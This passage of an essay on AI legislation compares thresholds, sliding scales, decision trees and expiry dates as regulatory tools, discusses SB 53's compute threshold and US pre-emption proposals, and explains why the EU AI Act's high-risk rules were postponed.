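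These weaknesses suggest using the measures together. A company's size or planned computation can determine whether it has to test its models, because both are known early. The test results can then determine what else the company must do. Regulators would also need the power to order tests of a small company's model when they had reason for concern about it.

### Laws that adjust themselves

Skladany wants legislators to write many such conditions into law now. A trigger switches a duty on at a set point, and a sliding scale makes it gradually stricter. A decision tree sets out different policies for different futures. For instance, if AI destroyed many jobs, one branch would raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich, and if AI created jobs, another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. For AI models, Skladany suggests rules that tighten limits on training with data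 about human psychological weaknesses as models become more capable. Skladany also suggests licences for AI engineers that become harder to get as the potential damage grows.

The proposal offers a way out of Collingridge's dilemma, since the legislature acts while the technology is easy to change but imposes few burdens until there is evidence of harm. Companies would also know in advance which obligations might apply to their next model. But legislators would still need some idea of which futures to plan for, and in 2021 European legislators would probably not have written a branch for chatbots. Some triggers would also be met for the wrong reasons. Unemployment rises in ordinary recessions, so a law tied to it would need an estimate of how many jobs were lost to AI, which economists would dispute for years.

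Sliding scales give companies less reason to cheat than triggers do. Suppose duties that cost $20 million begin when a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. A company whose model scores 52 can save the whole $20 million by getting the score down to 49, perhaps by testing the model badly. If the duties instead cost $400,000 per point, the same three-point drop saves only $1.2 million. The disadvantage of sliding scales is that many duties, such as having an outside auditor, can't be divided into small pieces.

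Expiry dates require less foresight. They force the legislature to reconsider a rule, which lapses if nobody defends it. But a legislature can renew a law without much thought. When 16 surveillance provisions of the USA Patriot Act were about to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry can also remove a useful protection because of an unrelated political dispute. A review date avoids that risk, but the legislature can ignore the review.

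The choice depends on how the rule is likely to fail. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviewed 62 works on obsolete laws and found that rules fail in four ways when circumstances change. People may stop obeying the rule, the chosen means may stop producing the intended result, the purpose may disappear, or the rule may start causing unexpected harm.

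The 10²⁶ threshold is a clear example of a rule that no longer serves its purpose. The most capable models still need watching, so the right remedy would be to change the number or add a capability test rather than let SB 53 expire. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can't change the number itself. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new law.

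Expiry is better suited to emergency measures and rules whose costs might be much larger than expected. For example, a temporary ban on a new kind of AI agent could lapse after 18 months unless the legislature had evidence that the danger remained. Companies would then have a reason to produce evidence that their agents are safe, although the legislature should have someone else check it.

### Who gets to decide

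In the United States, Congress could stop the states from making these choices by passing a law that overrides theirs, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so SB 53 and similar laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

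Two proposals in 2026 would have Congress override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would have to disclose and address catastrophic risks. The Senate negotiators' draft that Stan reported in September would also override state AI laws. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

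The strongest argument for pre-emption is that a model is the same in every state, so fifty sets of rules for building it would add costs without adding much safety. The argument against it is that nobody yet knows which rule works. If California uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and another state tries a test based on company size, everyone can compare the results. A federal rule with a bad threshold would apply the mistake nationwide. The three-year limit in the House draft is a sensible compromise if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state laws they replace. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, though companies would still face different rules.

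Europe already has a single law but has struggled to apply it on schedule. An amendment to the AI Act postponed its high-risk rules, including Article 14, to December 2027 or later, and took effect six days before many of them were due to apply. The rules were postponed mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready and several governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules.

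The European Commission originally proposed that the rules start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case that took too long. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Their choice was reasonable, because companies can plan more easily around a fixed date than around a future Commission decision, and companies that help write the standards might have had a reason to work slowly under the Commission's proposal. But legislators can still postpone a fixed date. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, and they may be less willing to prepare for December 2027. Legislators who want a duty to start on time should either set the date after the standard is finished or write a simpler duty that companies can follow without a standard.
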